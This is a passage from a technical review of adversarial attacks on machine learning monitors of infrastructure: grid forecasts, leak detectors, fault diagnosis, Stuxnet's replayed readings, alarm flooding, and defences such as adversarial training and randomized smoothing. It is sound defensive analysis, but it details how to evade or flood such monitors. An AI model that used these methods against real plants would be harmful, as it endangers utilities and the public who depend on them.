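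Suppose an operator holds 50 MW of reserve, and demand forecasts have normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20 MW. Demand exceeds the forecast by more than the reserve about 0.6% of the time. An attacker then lowers every forecast by 30 MW. The reserve could easily cover 30 MW alone, but now only 20 MW remains for ordinary errors, and the chance of a shortfall rises to 16%. In general,

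$$P(\text{shortfall}) = P\!\left(Z > \frac{R-a}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $R$ is the reserve, $a$ is the amount by which the attacker lowers the forecast, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of ordinary errors and $Z$ is a standard normal variable. A bounded error can therefore matter even if it is smaller than the reserve, particularly if it always points the same way.

If the attacker raises the forecast instead, the operator pays for generation that nobody needs. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025), which studies poisoned load records, also links overestimates to economic losses and treats underestimates as attempts to cause blackouts.

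Reserves must also respond in time. A 50 MW reserve that can add 5 MW a minute provides only 20 MW in the first four minutes. Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, found a similar limit in a simulated recovery from a blackout. Their 123-bus local grid had split into four islands, and operators reconnected each island in stages, using load forecasts to plan the order. The researchers altered the weather data behind the forecasts for seven buses, then checked whether the resulting plans worked with the true loads.

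In one island, the forecast and true loads differed by 21 kW in the first stage, and the generators covered the difference. In the second stage, the loads differed by 22 kW (2,822 kW forecast, 2,844 kW true), but this time the plan failed. From that stage onwards, the model limited how quickly the balancing generators could change their output, to protect the grid's frequency.

That failure left 81% of the island's load without power in the simulation. Of the other three islands, one recovered fully, and two still had 22% and 1% of their load without power. These figures probably overstate the damage. The model counts a stage as failed if no solution satisfies all its limits, whereas a real crew might reconnect slightly less load or adjust other generators. Chao and colleagues suggest having other generators carry more of the early load, so that the balancing generators keep room to respond.

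They report that changing four weather values was enough to cause the worst failure. However, their method selects the four most influential values again at every step, so it could change more than four in total.

### A larger error can cost less

Suppose a factory needs one megawatt-hour of electricity and can run in any of three hours. It buys in the hour with the lowest forecast price.

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Average forecast error | Factory pays |
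|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True prices | €40 | €60 | €80 | – | – |
| Forecast shifted up | €140 | €160 | €180 | €100 | €40 |
| Forecast reversed | €80 | €60 | €40 | €27 | €80 |

The first false forecast is much less accurate but does no harm, because hour 1 still looks cheapest. The second doubles the factory's cost.

Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, found the same pattern with German electricity prices. They altered the inputs to a price forecaster, which were the previous day's prices and forecasts of demand, wind and solar power. One attack was designed to make the forecast as wrong as possible, and the other to turn the daily price curve upside down. The first caused forecast errors two to three times as large, but the second cost a simulated factory more money.

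Without an attack, scheduling production around prices saved the factory between 3.2% and 8.3% of its electricity bill, depending on how much spare capacity it had. Kortmann and Cramer judged that a person might overlook input changes of up to a tenth of a standard deviation. Under attacks within that limit, the factory kept about 90% of its savings, so an attack would cost the version with the most spare capacity a little under 1% of its bill. At half a standard deviation, the upside-down attack eliminated that version's savings, but the altered inputs had obvious jumps.

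These costs come from one month of price data and an attacker with white-box knowledge, and they are for a factory where only money is at risk. Kortmann and Cramer cite earlier simulations in which manipulated wind and solar forecasts caused high economic losses and potential grid instability.

### Finding a leak detector's blind spot

An attacker may be able to avoid a leak detector without falsifying any readings. *Adversarial Attacks on Leakage Detectors in Water Distribution Networks* (Stahlhofen, Artelt and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who looks for the place where the largest undetected leak could occur. The paper tests three search methods on two benchmark networks.

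In a simplified version, a leak of $q$ litres a second at location $\ell$ lowers the pressure at sensor $s$ by $k_{s\ell}\,q$, and the detector raises an alarm if any sensor's pressure drops by more than $\theta$. The largest leak that escapes detection at that location is

$$q_{\max}(\ell) = \min_{s}\frac{\theta}{k_{s\ell}}.$$

Suppose the alarm limit is a pressure drop of 0.5 metres of water. If each litre a second of leakage lowers the most responsive sensor's reading by 0.1 metres, leaks of up to 5 litres a second go unnoticed. At a location where the reading falls by only 0.02 metres, a leak can reach 25 litres a second, or 2,160 cubic metres of water a day, before it triggers the alarm. The attacker looks for the location where the largest leak would go unnoticed.

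This is not an evasion attack as defined here, because the readings are true. A utility could still run the same search to decide where to put its next sensor, because an accidental leak could start in the same place.

### Fault diagnosis in a simulated chemical plant

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks on three neural networks that monitored the Tennessee Eastman process, the simulated chemical plant that Kravchik and colleagues used in their poisoning tests. Each network received 32 time steps from 52 sensors and classified the plant as normal or as having one of 28 faults. Without an attack, the networks were right 89–91% of the time.

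The attacker could shift every reading by a fraction of its standard deviation. The table gives the simplest network's accuracy under random noise and under two single-step gradient attacks, one using the network's own gradients and the other using a surrogate's.

| Maximum shift (standard deviations) | Random noise | Gradient attack, white-box | Gradient attack, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
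| 0.03 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.31 |

The smallest shift would be only 0.03 °C for a temperature with a standard deviation of 2 °C. Random noise of that size did no harm, but either attack made the network wrong at least a third of the time. With a shift of 0.15, random noise did almost as much damage as the white-box attack, so this network might also perform poorly with an ageing sensor.

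The surrogate attack needed only the inputs and outputs of the diagnosis system, and Pozdnyakov and colleagues consider it the easiest to carry out, but it still assumes that the attacker can alter all 52 sensors. The results also don't distinguish between types of error. Classifying a fault as normal leads to a missed repair, naming the wrong fault leads to the wrong repair, and a false alarm may lead to a needless shutdown.

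On the same simulated plant, *A Methodology for Evaluating the Robustness of Anomaly Detectors to Adversarial Attacks* found that attackers needed far larger changes. They had to change a sample by 60% to fool a recurrent network and by 111% to fool a convolutional one. These networks detected cyberattacks instead of diagnosing faults, and the study measured changes differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

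The study also counted an altered sample only if separate models still classified it as anomalous. An attacker who deceives only the monitor doesn't need to meet that condition, so the 60% and 111% figures may overstate how hard concealment would be.

### Tampering with a working ventilator

Many rotating machines have a vibration sensor, and a model uses its signal to identify faults. *Adversarial Attacks on Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (2021) altered such signals digitally and severely reduced the accuracy of six common types of network, according to *Exposing Vulnerabilities* (Bezyrgiannidis, Polymeropoulos and colleagues, 2025). Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues instead physically altered a ventilator at a fibre factory during scheduled production stops, then tested four networks trained on normal operation and three kinds of fault. The table shows how the most accurate network responded.

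| Physical change | Most common diagnosis | Share of diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor moved 5 mm and turned 15° | Normal | 50% |
| Motor mounting bolt loosened | Support cracking | 67% |
| Bearing fitted off-centre on a worn shaft | Normal | 69% |
| Bearing cap loosened | Bearing fault | 61% |
| Magnet attached to the impeller | Impeller imbalance | 89% |

The researchers averaged the last column into a "confusion" score and treated a higher score as worse. That seems wrong for several of these changes. A magnet unbalances an impeller, so the last diagnosis would send a technician to the right part, but it counts as the worst result. The off-centre bearing is a more serious failure because the network usually missed a real mechanical problem.

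Moving the sensor was the only change that affected the reading but not the machine, so "normal" was the correct diagnosis and the half of the diagnoses that reported a fault were wrong. This suggests that someone with a few minutes beside a machine, and no computer access, could cause persistent false alarms. However, the result comes from one fan, and the researchers chose the changes to imitate maintenance errors, not to find the most misleading sensor position.

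Blakely's tests are an intermediate case because they applied artificial disturbances to data recorded at a real sodium-cooling facility. One detector scored how quickly readings changed. It could not distinguish a constant offset from normal operation, since adding the same amount to every reading does not affect the differences between them. It also ranked sensors stuck at an abnormal value as less suspicious than healthy ones, which always show some noise. A statistical detector that compared the readings' levels separated the stuck sensors from normal data perfectly. Blakely therefore warns against keeping only detectors that measure the same kind of quantity.

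Replay attacks defeated every kind of detector that Blakely compared. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the best detector of each kind had a detection rate of 0.00 on both the real plant's data and the simulator's. The real plant was in a steady state for nearly all of the recording, so earlier readings probably looked much like current ones.

### Bridges and inspection photographs

Structural monitoring of bridges often relies on vibration too. In the simplest model, a structure with stiffness $k$ and mass $m$ vibrates at a natural frequency of

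$$f = \frac{1}{2\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{m}}.$$

If damage reduces a structure's stiffness by 10%, a natural frequency of 2.00 Hz falls to about 1.90 Hz. To hide the damage, an attacker would have to supply signals that still vibrate at 2.00 Hz, and if several sensors detect the same vibration, the false signals would have to agree. Real monitors use more than one frequency and have to allow for temperature and traffic, which also change the signal. *Enhancing robustness of data-driven SHM models* (2024) applies adversarial training to models of this kind and cites an earlier study of their vulnerability to attack.

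Attackers have different opportunities when a model inspects images. *Segmentation and Defect Classification of the Power Line Insulators* (2020) describes drones that photograph insulators against mountains, fields and buildings, so that software can find the insulators and classify their defects. An attacker who can edit the stored photographs has nearly the same freedom as in ordinary image experiments. If the attacker can reach only the power line, they have to put a misleading pattern on or near the insulator that works from different distances and angles and in different light.

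Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues note that stickers on road signs have misled image classifiers, but this doesn't show how often a physical pattern would fool a model that inspects insulators. The consequences of an error would take longer to appear than in a control room. A missed crack might remain until the next inspection, while a false defect would send out a crew unnecessarily. A utility can limit both problems by keeping the original files and taking a second photograph before it acts.

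### Alarm flooding as an aim in itself

If alarm flooding makes a monitor repeatedly report a fault in a healthy ventilator, operators can stop production to inspect it or learn to ignore the monitor, and either response benefits the attacker. Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues list false alarms, unplanned stoppages and overlooked failures as possible results, but they did not measure the cost of any of these.

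Flooding can also make a later attack easier. Suppose a control room normally gets three false alarms a day and has time to investigate six alarms. On the day of a real fault, an attacker causes 57 more false alarms, bringing the total to 60. If staff choose at random which alarms to investigate, they have about a 10% chance of investigating the real one.

In Ahsan and Liu's simulation of false alarms, the simulated team worked through alerts at a fixed rate, so the delays don't include the effect of staff taking alarms less seriously. Blakely lets each site decide how many false alarms its control room can tolerate.

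A monitor that makes decisions less often limits how many false alarms an attacker can cause. One of Blakely's detectors produces about one score every ten minutes, compared with one every 30 seconds for a detector that evaluates each sample. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would raise about one false alarm a week instead of three a day. An attacker who could make every decision wrong would cause at most 144 false alarms a day instead of 2,880. But such a monitor might take ten minutes to report a real fault.

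## Has evasion been seen outside the laboratory?

There appears to be no public record of an attacker evading a machine learning monitor at a water utility, power grid or other infrastructure site. Criminals have evaded at least one machine learning model elsewhere, a tax office's face recognition system. Stuxnet, the best-known sabotage of an industrial plant, used false readings to conceal the attack, but the plant apparently had no machine learning monitor.

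### Stuxnet's recorded readings

Stuxnet was malicious software written to damage the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. How much damage it did is unclear. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, analysed the code and found two separate attacks.

The earlier attack raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges to strain their rotors. It first recorded 21 seconds of sensor values, then replayed them in a loop while the real pressure rose. The operators' screens, any alarm software and the plant's own control program received the recorded values.

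This was a replay attack, but it didn't evade a learned model. The protection system Langner describes relied on set points, such as a pressure above which a valve opened to release gas. To deceive such a system, an attacker needs readings that stay within the usual limits and doesn't have to work out what a trained model would accept.

A learned monitor might also have accepted the loop, because every value in it was genuine. In Blakely's tests, replay defeated every kind of detector at a plant in a steady state. But sensor noise rarely repeats exactly, and a 21-second loop repeats about 171 times in an hour, so a simple check for identical stretches of data could have exposed it. Comparing the controllers' records with the historian's would probably not have helped, because the false values originated inside the controllers.

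The later attack, from 2009, changed the speed of the rotors. It drove them from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes, and about a month later it slowed them almost to a stop and sped them up again. Langner found that this version did not replay recordings, although many accounts say it did. It suspended the normal control program, which then stopped updating the speeds stored in the controller. Any screen that displayed those speeds would have shown the last values from before the attack. Rotor speed is normally constant, so a frozen value would have looked right. The effect was much like the flat line that Erba and Tippenhauer used against learned detectors.

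Langner points out that staff could have heard the rotors slow down and speed up if they had taken off their ear protection. The sound would have given them an independent check that the attackers had no way to falsify.

### Evasion of learned products in other sectors

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI called the *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems*, or ATLAS. It grades each technique by the evidence that attackers can use it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines the three grades. A "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and a "realized" one has been used in a real attack. The following are some of the grades from the November 2025 version.

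| Technique | Grade |
|---|---|
| Evading a model, by any method | Realized |
| Changing the input by hand | Realized |
| Optimising the input with full access to the model | Demonstrated |
| Optimising the input by querying the model | Demonstrated |
| Transferring an attack from a surrogate model | Demonstrated |
| Flooding a model with data that causes extra detections | Feasible |

Much of the research on infrastructure monitors uses the three methods graded "demonstrated". The grades cover every sector, so "realized" doesn't mean that anyone has used a technique against a utility.

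Of the first six case studies in ATLAS, four are exercises by researchers, one is a poisoning incident and one is an evasion incident. In the evasion incident, two people in China defeated the face recognition check on a Shanghai tax system. They bought photographs and identity data, turned the photographs into videos with blinking eyes, and fed these to the system in place of the phone camera's output. According to MITRE, they fraudulently collected $77 million. They didn't need to calculate small changes to an image because they could replace the camera's output, much as a replay attacker replaces a tank level reading.

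The exercises show that security products that use machine learning can be easy to evade. In one, researchers at a security company built a model similar to the company's detector of malicious web traffic. The model flagged known malicious messages with more than 99% confidence. After the researchers removed some header fields, it classified the same messages as harmless with more than 80% confidence.

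Researchers found simple changes that made an antivirus product based on machine learning accept malicious files. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, says the reported success rate was about 85%, compared with 50% in the vendor's tests. It judged that even unsophisticated attackers could do the same. According to MITRE, the researchers had used the product's detailed logs to learn how it scored files. A utility therefore has reason to restrict access to its monitor's scores as well as its alarms.

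Gradient methods have also worked against real products, though again in exercises. In one case on PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes ATLAS cases, researchers used gradients on a surrogate model to alter files, most of which then evaded an antimalware product. In another case on the site, a red team, which attacks a system to test it, had the model behind a production service. The team prepared altered inputs offline, and they worked against the live service.

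*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases drawn mainly from ATLAS. In some, academics attacked production systems without malice. The paper objected to treating such exercises as evidence of a real threat, because it was unclear who would want to carry out the same attacks maliciously. That is a fair objection to using the exercises to estimate how often attacks happen, but they are still good evidence that the products had weaknesses.

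### Why the lack of reports is weak evidence

If an evasion attack succeeds, the monitor raises no alarm for the operator to investigate. If a tank then overflows, staff may blame a stuck sensor or a poor model. To show that someone had evaded the monitor, an investigator would need its stored inputs and an independent record of what happened. For others to learn of the attack, the operator would then have to publish the finding, which could embarrass the company and help other attackers.

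Suppose operators notice 20% of concealed attacks, investigators establish in half of those cases that someone fooled a monitor, and operators publish one in ten of those findings. The chance that any one attack becomes public is then 1%. If $q$ is that chance and $N$ is the number of attacks, the chance of seeing no reports at all is

$$P(\text{no reports}) = (1-q)^N.$$

With 50 attacks, the chance of no reports is about 61%. It would fall to 5% only after about 300 attacks. The three percentages are invented, but the real ones would have to be much higher for the lack of reports to be reassuring.

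Stuxnet shows that an attack can stay hidden for years. Someone submitted a sample of the earlier version to a shared virus-scanning service in 2007, but no antivirus company understood it at the time. Researchers discovered the later version in 2010 because it spread by itself and behaved strangely on ordinary computers. Langner believes they might never have found the earlier version without the later one.

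Unlike concealment, alarm flooding works only if operators notice the alarms. The lack of reported cases is therefore somewhat better evidence that flooding is rare than that concealment is rare. Even so, operators might blame a burst of false alarms on a badly tuned model and never look for an attacker.

The number of possible cases also depends on how many utilities run learned monitors, and reliable public figures seem to be lacking. Vendors' surveys, such as Nozomi Networks' *State of AI in OT Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), cover the adoption of AI in industrial security more broadly. ("OT", or operational technology, means the computers and equipment that run physical processes.) A company might use AI to summarise security alerts, for example, without using a model to check its tank levels. To estimate how exposed utilities are to evasion, researchers would need to know how many run a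 learned monitor on live data and whether operators act on its alarms.

The chance of a public report depends heavily on what share of plants use learned monitors. Suppose intruders reach the control systems of 200 plants and try to conceal an attack wherever they find a learned monitor. If 5% of the plants have one, there would be ten attempts, and at the 1% rate above, the chance of at least one public report would be about 10%. If half the plants have one, there would be 100 attempts, and the chance would be about 63%.

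### Do real attackers compute gradients?

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that attackers use simple tactics against machine learning systems, and that security teams have therefore given low priority to defending against the elaborate attacks in research papers. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations.

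Apruzzese and colleagues also examined a working phishing detector. In July 2022 it could not confidently classify some 9,000 web pages, which human experts then had to check. In a 2023 presentation of the paper, the researchers reported that the vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. They examined a small subset of the rest closely and found tricks that had been known for decades. This is some of the best evidence of real attackers causing problems for a security product that uses machine learning, although an uncertain result isn't the same as a successful evasion.

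Their explanation is that an attacker will choose whichever working method takes the fewest resources. Researchers usually measure those resources by counting queries to the model, which leaves out human effort. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

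The model is also seldom the only obstacle. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a spam filter at Facebook with several layers, some learned and some not, and an attacker has to get past all of them. The filter does not return its verdicts instantly, which makes trial and error harder. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues likewise note in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study models in isolation, whereas in practice models are parts of larger systems. A utility that keeps range alarms and engineers' rules alongside its monitor has a similar arrangement on a smaller scale.

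*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar case about network traffic monitors and describes simple changes made without knowledge of the model as the most practical attacks.

The comparison with phishing is weakened by differences in how the attacks work. A phisher can send thousands of messages and lose little when most of them fail, whereas someone attacking a water plant may get only one attempt and so has more reason to prepare carefully. But Stuxnet's developers knew their target in detail and evidently had large resources, and they still used replay. They might have prepared something more elaborate if the plant had used a learned monitor.

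Simple attacks can also be effective. In experiments, delayed messages and flat lines have reduced some industrial detectors' recall to almost nothing. Attackers can also search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one at each step. When Apruzzese and colleagues consider whether real attackers compute gradients, they answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)". Their evidence is a good reason for a utility to test simple attacks first, but it doesn't show that attackers won't use more complex ones later.

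### Does AI make elaborate attacks more likely?

One reply to Apruzzese and colleagues is that AI reduces the expertise an attacker needs, so methods that once required a specialist could become common. There is strong recent evidence that AI helps people break into computer systems, but much less that it helps them fool machine learning monitors.

On 5 December 2026, the FBI warned that attackers had been using AI agents against government, law enforcement and critical infrastructure organisations worldwide since at least October. According to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), the agents automate the steps of an intrusion, from scouting a network to stealing data, while people choose the targets and oversee the work. Earlier that week, CISA, the US cyber agency, said it had responded to "numerous" such incidents, some at infrastructure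 organisations. In several attacks, one group gained privileged access to an organisation's cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting it.

These warnings are limited evidence about attacks on industrial equipment. The FBI referred to "multiple critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement" (quoted in Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*), which covers much more than water and power. The FBI aimed its advice particularly at organisations that run online applications, cloud services and systems open to customers or suppliers. It named no victims, and CISA gave no count and didn't separate attempts from successful break-ins. CISA also found that the new tools change the speed and number of attacks, but not the techniques or the weaknesses they exploit.

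*The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published on 17 November 2026 by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, deals more directly with industrial systems. The group says attackers already use AI to find vulnerabilities, compromise devices and target industrial controllers too quickly for traditional defences to keep up. The report draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 people from infrastructure companies, government and the security field. Such discussions are useful for learning what worries practitioners, but they can't establish how often these attacks happen.

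AI-assisted intrusion still matters for evasion because an attacker usually needs access to a plant's data before they can falsify it. If more intruders gain that access, more of them could attempt evasion. They would also need to control the right signals and predict how the process will respond, and an AI agent that is good at breaking into office computers may not be good at either.

Calculating the evasive inputs was probably never the main obstacle. MITRE notes that researchers have published free software libraries for attacking models, which attackers could use. AI could save attackers more work on tasks specific to the plant, such as interpreting a stolen historian database or training a surrogate model on it. That is plausible given what current AI agents can do, but it needs testing on industrial data.

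Even if AI makes attacks faster to prepare, attackers won't necessarily change which method they choose. Suppose replay takes ten days to prepare and a gradient attack takes 100. If AI makes both ten times faster, they take one day and ten days, and the attacker still prefers replay. The gradient attack becomes attractive if AI speeds it up far more than replay, or if the plant has a defence that stops replay. A utility that blocks simple attacks should therefore expect the remaining attackers to be more capable, and AI may increase their number.

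## Which defences hold up?

Changes to the monitoring model have so far given modest or unreliable protection on infrastructure data. Measures outside the model, such as a second sensor with its own cable, can protect better because they give the attacker something else to falsify. But each depends on some part of the plant that the attacker hasn't reached.

A defence also has to work against an adaptive attacker, one who knows about the defence and designs the attack around it. NIST describes many defences that did well against standard attacks but failed against tailored ones. Researchers got past 10 methods of detecting altered inputs in one evaluation and 13 published defences in another.

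### Training on altered inputs

Adversarial training shows the model altered inputs together with their correct answers. If $f_w$ is a model with parameters $w$, and $L$ measures how far its output is from the correct answer $y$, the training solves

$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_w(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Adversarial training finds the most damaging change $\delta$ to a training input, up to a size of $\epsilon$, then adjusts the model's parameters to keep the loss low despite that change. The software repeats both steps, attacking the updated model each time. This is slow, and according to NIST it usually makes the model less accurate on unaltered data.

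The method can work well when the training data contain the right answers. For example, it made the German wind forecaster far more robust and only slightly reduced its ordinary accuracy. Most anomaly detectors, however, learn only from normal data, so $y$ is always "normal" and the method trains them to accept slightly altered normal readings. That should help against alarm flooding, but the training includes no disguised attacks.

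Cao, Lin and Chen (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model*, raised the same objection and tested adversarial training on two detectors that look for defects in photographs of factory products. They measured AUC, the percentage chance that a defective item gets a higher anomaly score than a sound one, so 50 is no better than guessing. Under attack, adversarial training raised one detector's AUC from 15.2 to 26.4 but lowered the other's from 11.7 to 4.9. It also made both detectors slightly worse on unaltered photographs.

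The closest test on water data is by Flatscher, Stojanović and Özdenizci (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Anomaly Detection-Based IDS in OT Environments*. They trained the same autoencoder on BATADAL three ways: normally, on adversarially altered data, and with random noise added to the input. Adding noise takes less computation than adversarial training because it doesn't require attacking the model during training. They then ran a white-box attack on each version. The table gives the share of 407 attack samples that the attacker failed to hide.

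| Input features the attacker could change | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 51 | 22.7% | 18.3% | 22.0% |
| 37 | 24.7% | 18.8% | 21.5% |
| 25 | 26.7% | 22.5% | 25.7% |
| 13 | 42.1% | 44.3% | 39.1% |
| 1 | 60.9% | 58.2% | 61.3% |

Adversarial training made attacks easier to hide in four of the five rows. Flatscher and colleagues also found that, with all features available, the average change needed to hide a sample rose from 0.012 to 0.022. They treat this as a gain in robustness, but the average probably covers only the samples that the attacker managed to hide. If the attacker can hide some difficult samples for the first time, the large changes those samples need will raise the average even though the model has become worse.

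The last row is also less alarming than it looks. The attacker hid about 39% of the samples by changing one feature, but for the ordinary model the average change was less than a hundred-millionth of a unit, so the detector had probably been missing those samples before the attack.

On unaltered data, the three versions had F1 scores between 0.656 and 0.678, a difference Flatscher and colleagues attribute to chance. They give no false positive rates, so it is unknown whether the training causes more false alarms. The altered data in training may have differed too little from the original, since the random noise had a standard deviation of only 0.000015. Larger changes might work better, but the two adversarially trained classifiers in Ghosh and colleagues' benchmark also did badly, so a utility shouldn't count on this method to defend against concealment attacks.

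### Cleaning or filtering the input

A filter is meant to remove the attacker's change before the data reach the monitor. The simplest filter is a moving average. If it averages the last ten level readings, an attacker who adds 40 mm to one reading moves the average by only 4 mm. But if the attacker adds 40 mm to every reading, the average is wrong by the full 40 mm after ten readings. The filter also smooths out real changes, which delays the signal of a burst main.

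Cao and colleagues measured this trade-off with a much stronger filter, a diffusion model, which learns to remove random noise from pictures. The filter adds noise to drown out the attacker's change, then removes the noise. But a model trained on undamaged products tends to remove real scratches and dents as well.

| Treatment | AUC, unaltered pictures | AUC, attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 99.2 | 0.2 |
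| Filter, 5 noise steps | 93.2 | 22.7 |
| Filter, 25 steps | 89.6 | 42.4 |
| Filter, 100 steps | 78.7 | 53.2 |
| Filter, 300 steps | 63.0 | 49.6 |
| Diffusion model as the detector | 93.9 | 81.1 |

No setting removed the attack without also removing the defect. For the last row, the researchers instead compared the original picture with the repaired one and used the size of the difference as the anomaly score, so it no longer mattered that the repair removed both.

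An adaptive attacker, who averaged the gradient over many random draws of the noise, lowered the AUC from 81.3 to 73.9 on a second set of product pictures, so the defence mostly held up. However, the attack was limited to changing each pixel by less than 1% of the brightness range. An attacker who controls a level sensor can report 700 mm instead of 1,000 mm, and a defence that relies on masking small changes with noise may not cope with such a large one.

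Another option is to train a second model to recognise and reject altered inputs. Jia and colleagues tried this on SWaT and WADI with a neural network and a random forest. The random forest did better overall, but both learned from examples of the attack they were meant to catch. The researchers concluded that such a defence is hard to build without knowing the attack, and that the neural network didn't generalise to other systems and kinds of attack. Attackers can also make altered inputs harder to detect by adding less noise.

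### The approximate projection autoencoder

A small change to an ordinary autoencoder's input can cause a large change in its reproduction of that input. To limit this, Goodge, Hooi and colleagues (2020) proposed the approximate projection autoencoder in *Robustness of Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Under Adversarial Impact*. It searches for the best reproduction the network can make instead of relying on the first one.

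The network first compresses the readings $x$ into a short code $z$, and a decoder $D$ turns the code back into readings. The defence then adjusts the code in small steps,

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta\,\nabla_z \|x - D(z_t)\|^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, and calculates the error only at the end. If the search always found the closest reproduction, the anomaly score would be the distance from $x$ to the set of readings the network can produce. By the triangle inequality, a change of size $\|\delta\|$ could then alter that distance by at most $\|\delta\|$.

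The earlier example with three pressure sensors shows how much protection this guarantee gives. That detector reproduces each reading as the mean of the three, which is already the closest point at which all sensors agree. The true readings of 4, 1 and 1 lie at a distance of 2.45 from that point, and the alarm limit corresponds to a distance of 1.22. The attacker therefore has to change the readings by an $L_2$ distance of at least 1.22, and reporting 3, 1.5 and 1.5 achieves this minimum. An attacker who can't touch the first sensor needs a larger change, 2.12, but the guarantee doesn't prevent it, and readings of 4, 4 and 4 still have an error of zero.

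The defence addresses small changes that exploit the network's instability, but not large, consistent ones. The second part of the method divides each signal's error by its typical error, so that signals the network always reproduces badly don't dominate the score. This improves detection but doesn't necessarily make evasion harder.

Goodge and colleagues used real testbed data but altered only anomalous samples, so Lo, Oza and Patel (2021), in *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection*, consider the method's robustness not fully tested. Cao and colleagues later tried it on product pictures with an attack designed for defences whose gradients are hard to calculate. The detector's AUC was only 64.7 even without an attack, and it fell to about 30 under both this attack and a standard one, so the specialised attack did no extra damage. The method may do better on tank levels in a water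 plant than on pictures. It needs more computing for every decision. Its search also reduces the error for anomalies as well as normal data, so engineers would have to set the threshold again and recheck the false positive rate.

Lo and colleagues proposed a defence that forces the compressed code to lie along a few directions learned in training. They found that it improved results on both attacked and unaltered data across five image and video datasets. On Cao and colleagues' product pictures, the same method had an AUC of 46.4 without an attack, slightly worse than guessing. Defences therefore need testing on each new kind of data.

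### Detectors with different time windows

A monitoring system can compare readings over both a short and a long window and raise an alarm if either comparison looks abnormal. An attacker then has to produce readings that look normal on both scales. Suppose a slow leak lowers a tank by 1 mm a minute and the level sensor's noise is about 2 mm. A detector that compares readings one minute apart can barely distinguish the leak from noise, but one that compares readings an hour apart would measure a drop of 60 mm. The short window catches sudden spikes more easily.

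If each detector has a false positive rate of 0.1%, the pair's rate is between 0.1% and 0.2%. At one decision every 30 seconds, that is three to six false alarms a day. An engineer could keep the total at three by making both thresholds stricter, but this would lower recall somewhat.

More evidence supports comparing readings over time than combining separate detectors. Such comparisons helped the support vector machine withstand flat lines and random values. Kravchik and colleagues' pair of detectors required far more poison than either detector alone, but that test covered poisoning, not evasion. A white-box attacker can search for readings that satisfy both detectors, and a full replay contains genuine patterns at every scale. Researchers would need to try both attacks before recommending a pair of detectors as protection against evasion.

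### Certified bounds

All the results so far come from tests against particular attacks, and a better attack could overturn them. Certified methods prove that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the model's classification. In randomized smoothing, the most widely used of these methods, the monitor makes many copies of its input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and reports the most common result. A small change by the attacker is then hard to distinguish from the noise and can't alter the classification of many copies.

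If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the probability of the verdict "anomaly" under that noise is at least $p$ (more than one half), then the verdict can't change for any $\delta$ with

$$\|\delta\|_2 < R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The monitor has to estimate $p$ from a limited number of copies. If all of 200 copies give the same verdict, it can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least $0.001^{1/200} \approx 0.966$, which gives $R \approx 1.83\sigma$.

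With readings scaled from 0 to 1 and $\sigma = 0.1$, the radius is 0.183. For a level sensor with a range of 1,000 mm, the certificate covers a false reading up to 183 mm from the true one if the attacker changes nothing else. If the attacker changes all 51 SWaT signals equally, the certificate covers changes of up to about 2.6% of each signal's range. However, the monitor has to recognise anomalies in level readings despite added noise with a standard deviation of 100 mm. It also has to classify 200 inputs for each decision, which is feasible for a slow water process but might take too long for a fast controller.

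More noise gives a larger guaranteed radius only if the model is still accurate on noisy inputs. In Cao and colleagues' tests on pictures of bottles, $\sigma = 0.125$ gave an AUC of 99.9 without an attack and a guaranteed AUC of 92.0 for changes up to 0.1, but no guarantee at 0.2. Doubling the noise gave a guaranteed AUC of only 12.4 at 0.2 and reduced the AUC without an attack to 66.5. On pictures of a metal mesh, where the defects presumably survived the noise better, the same setting guaranteed 98.2.

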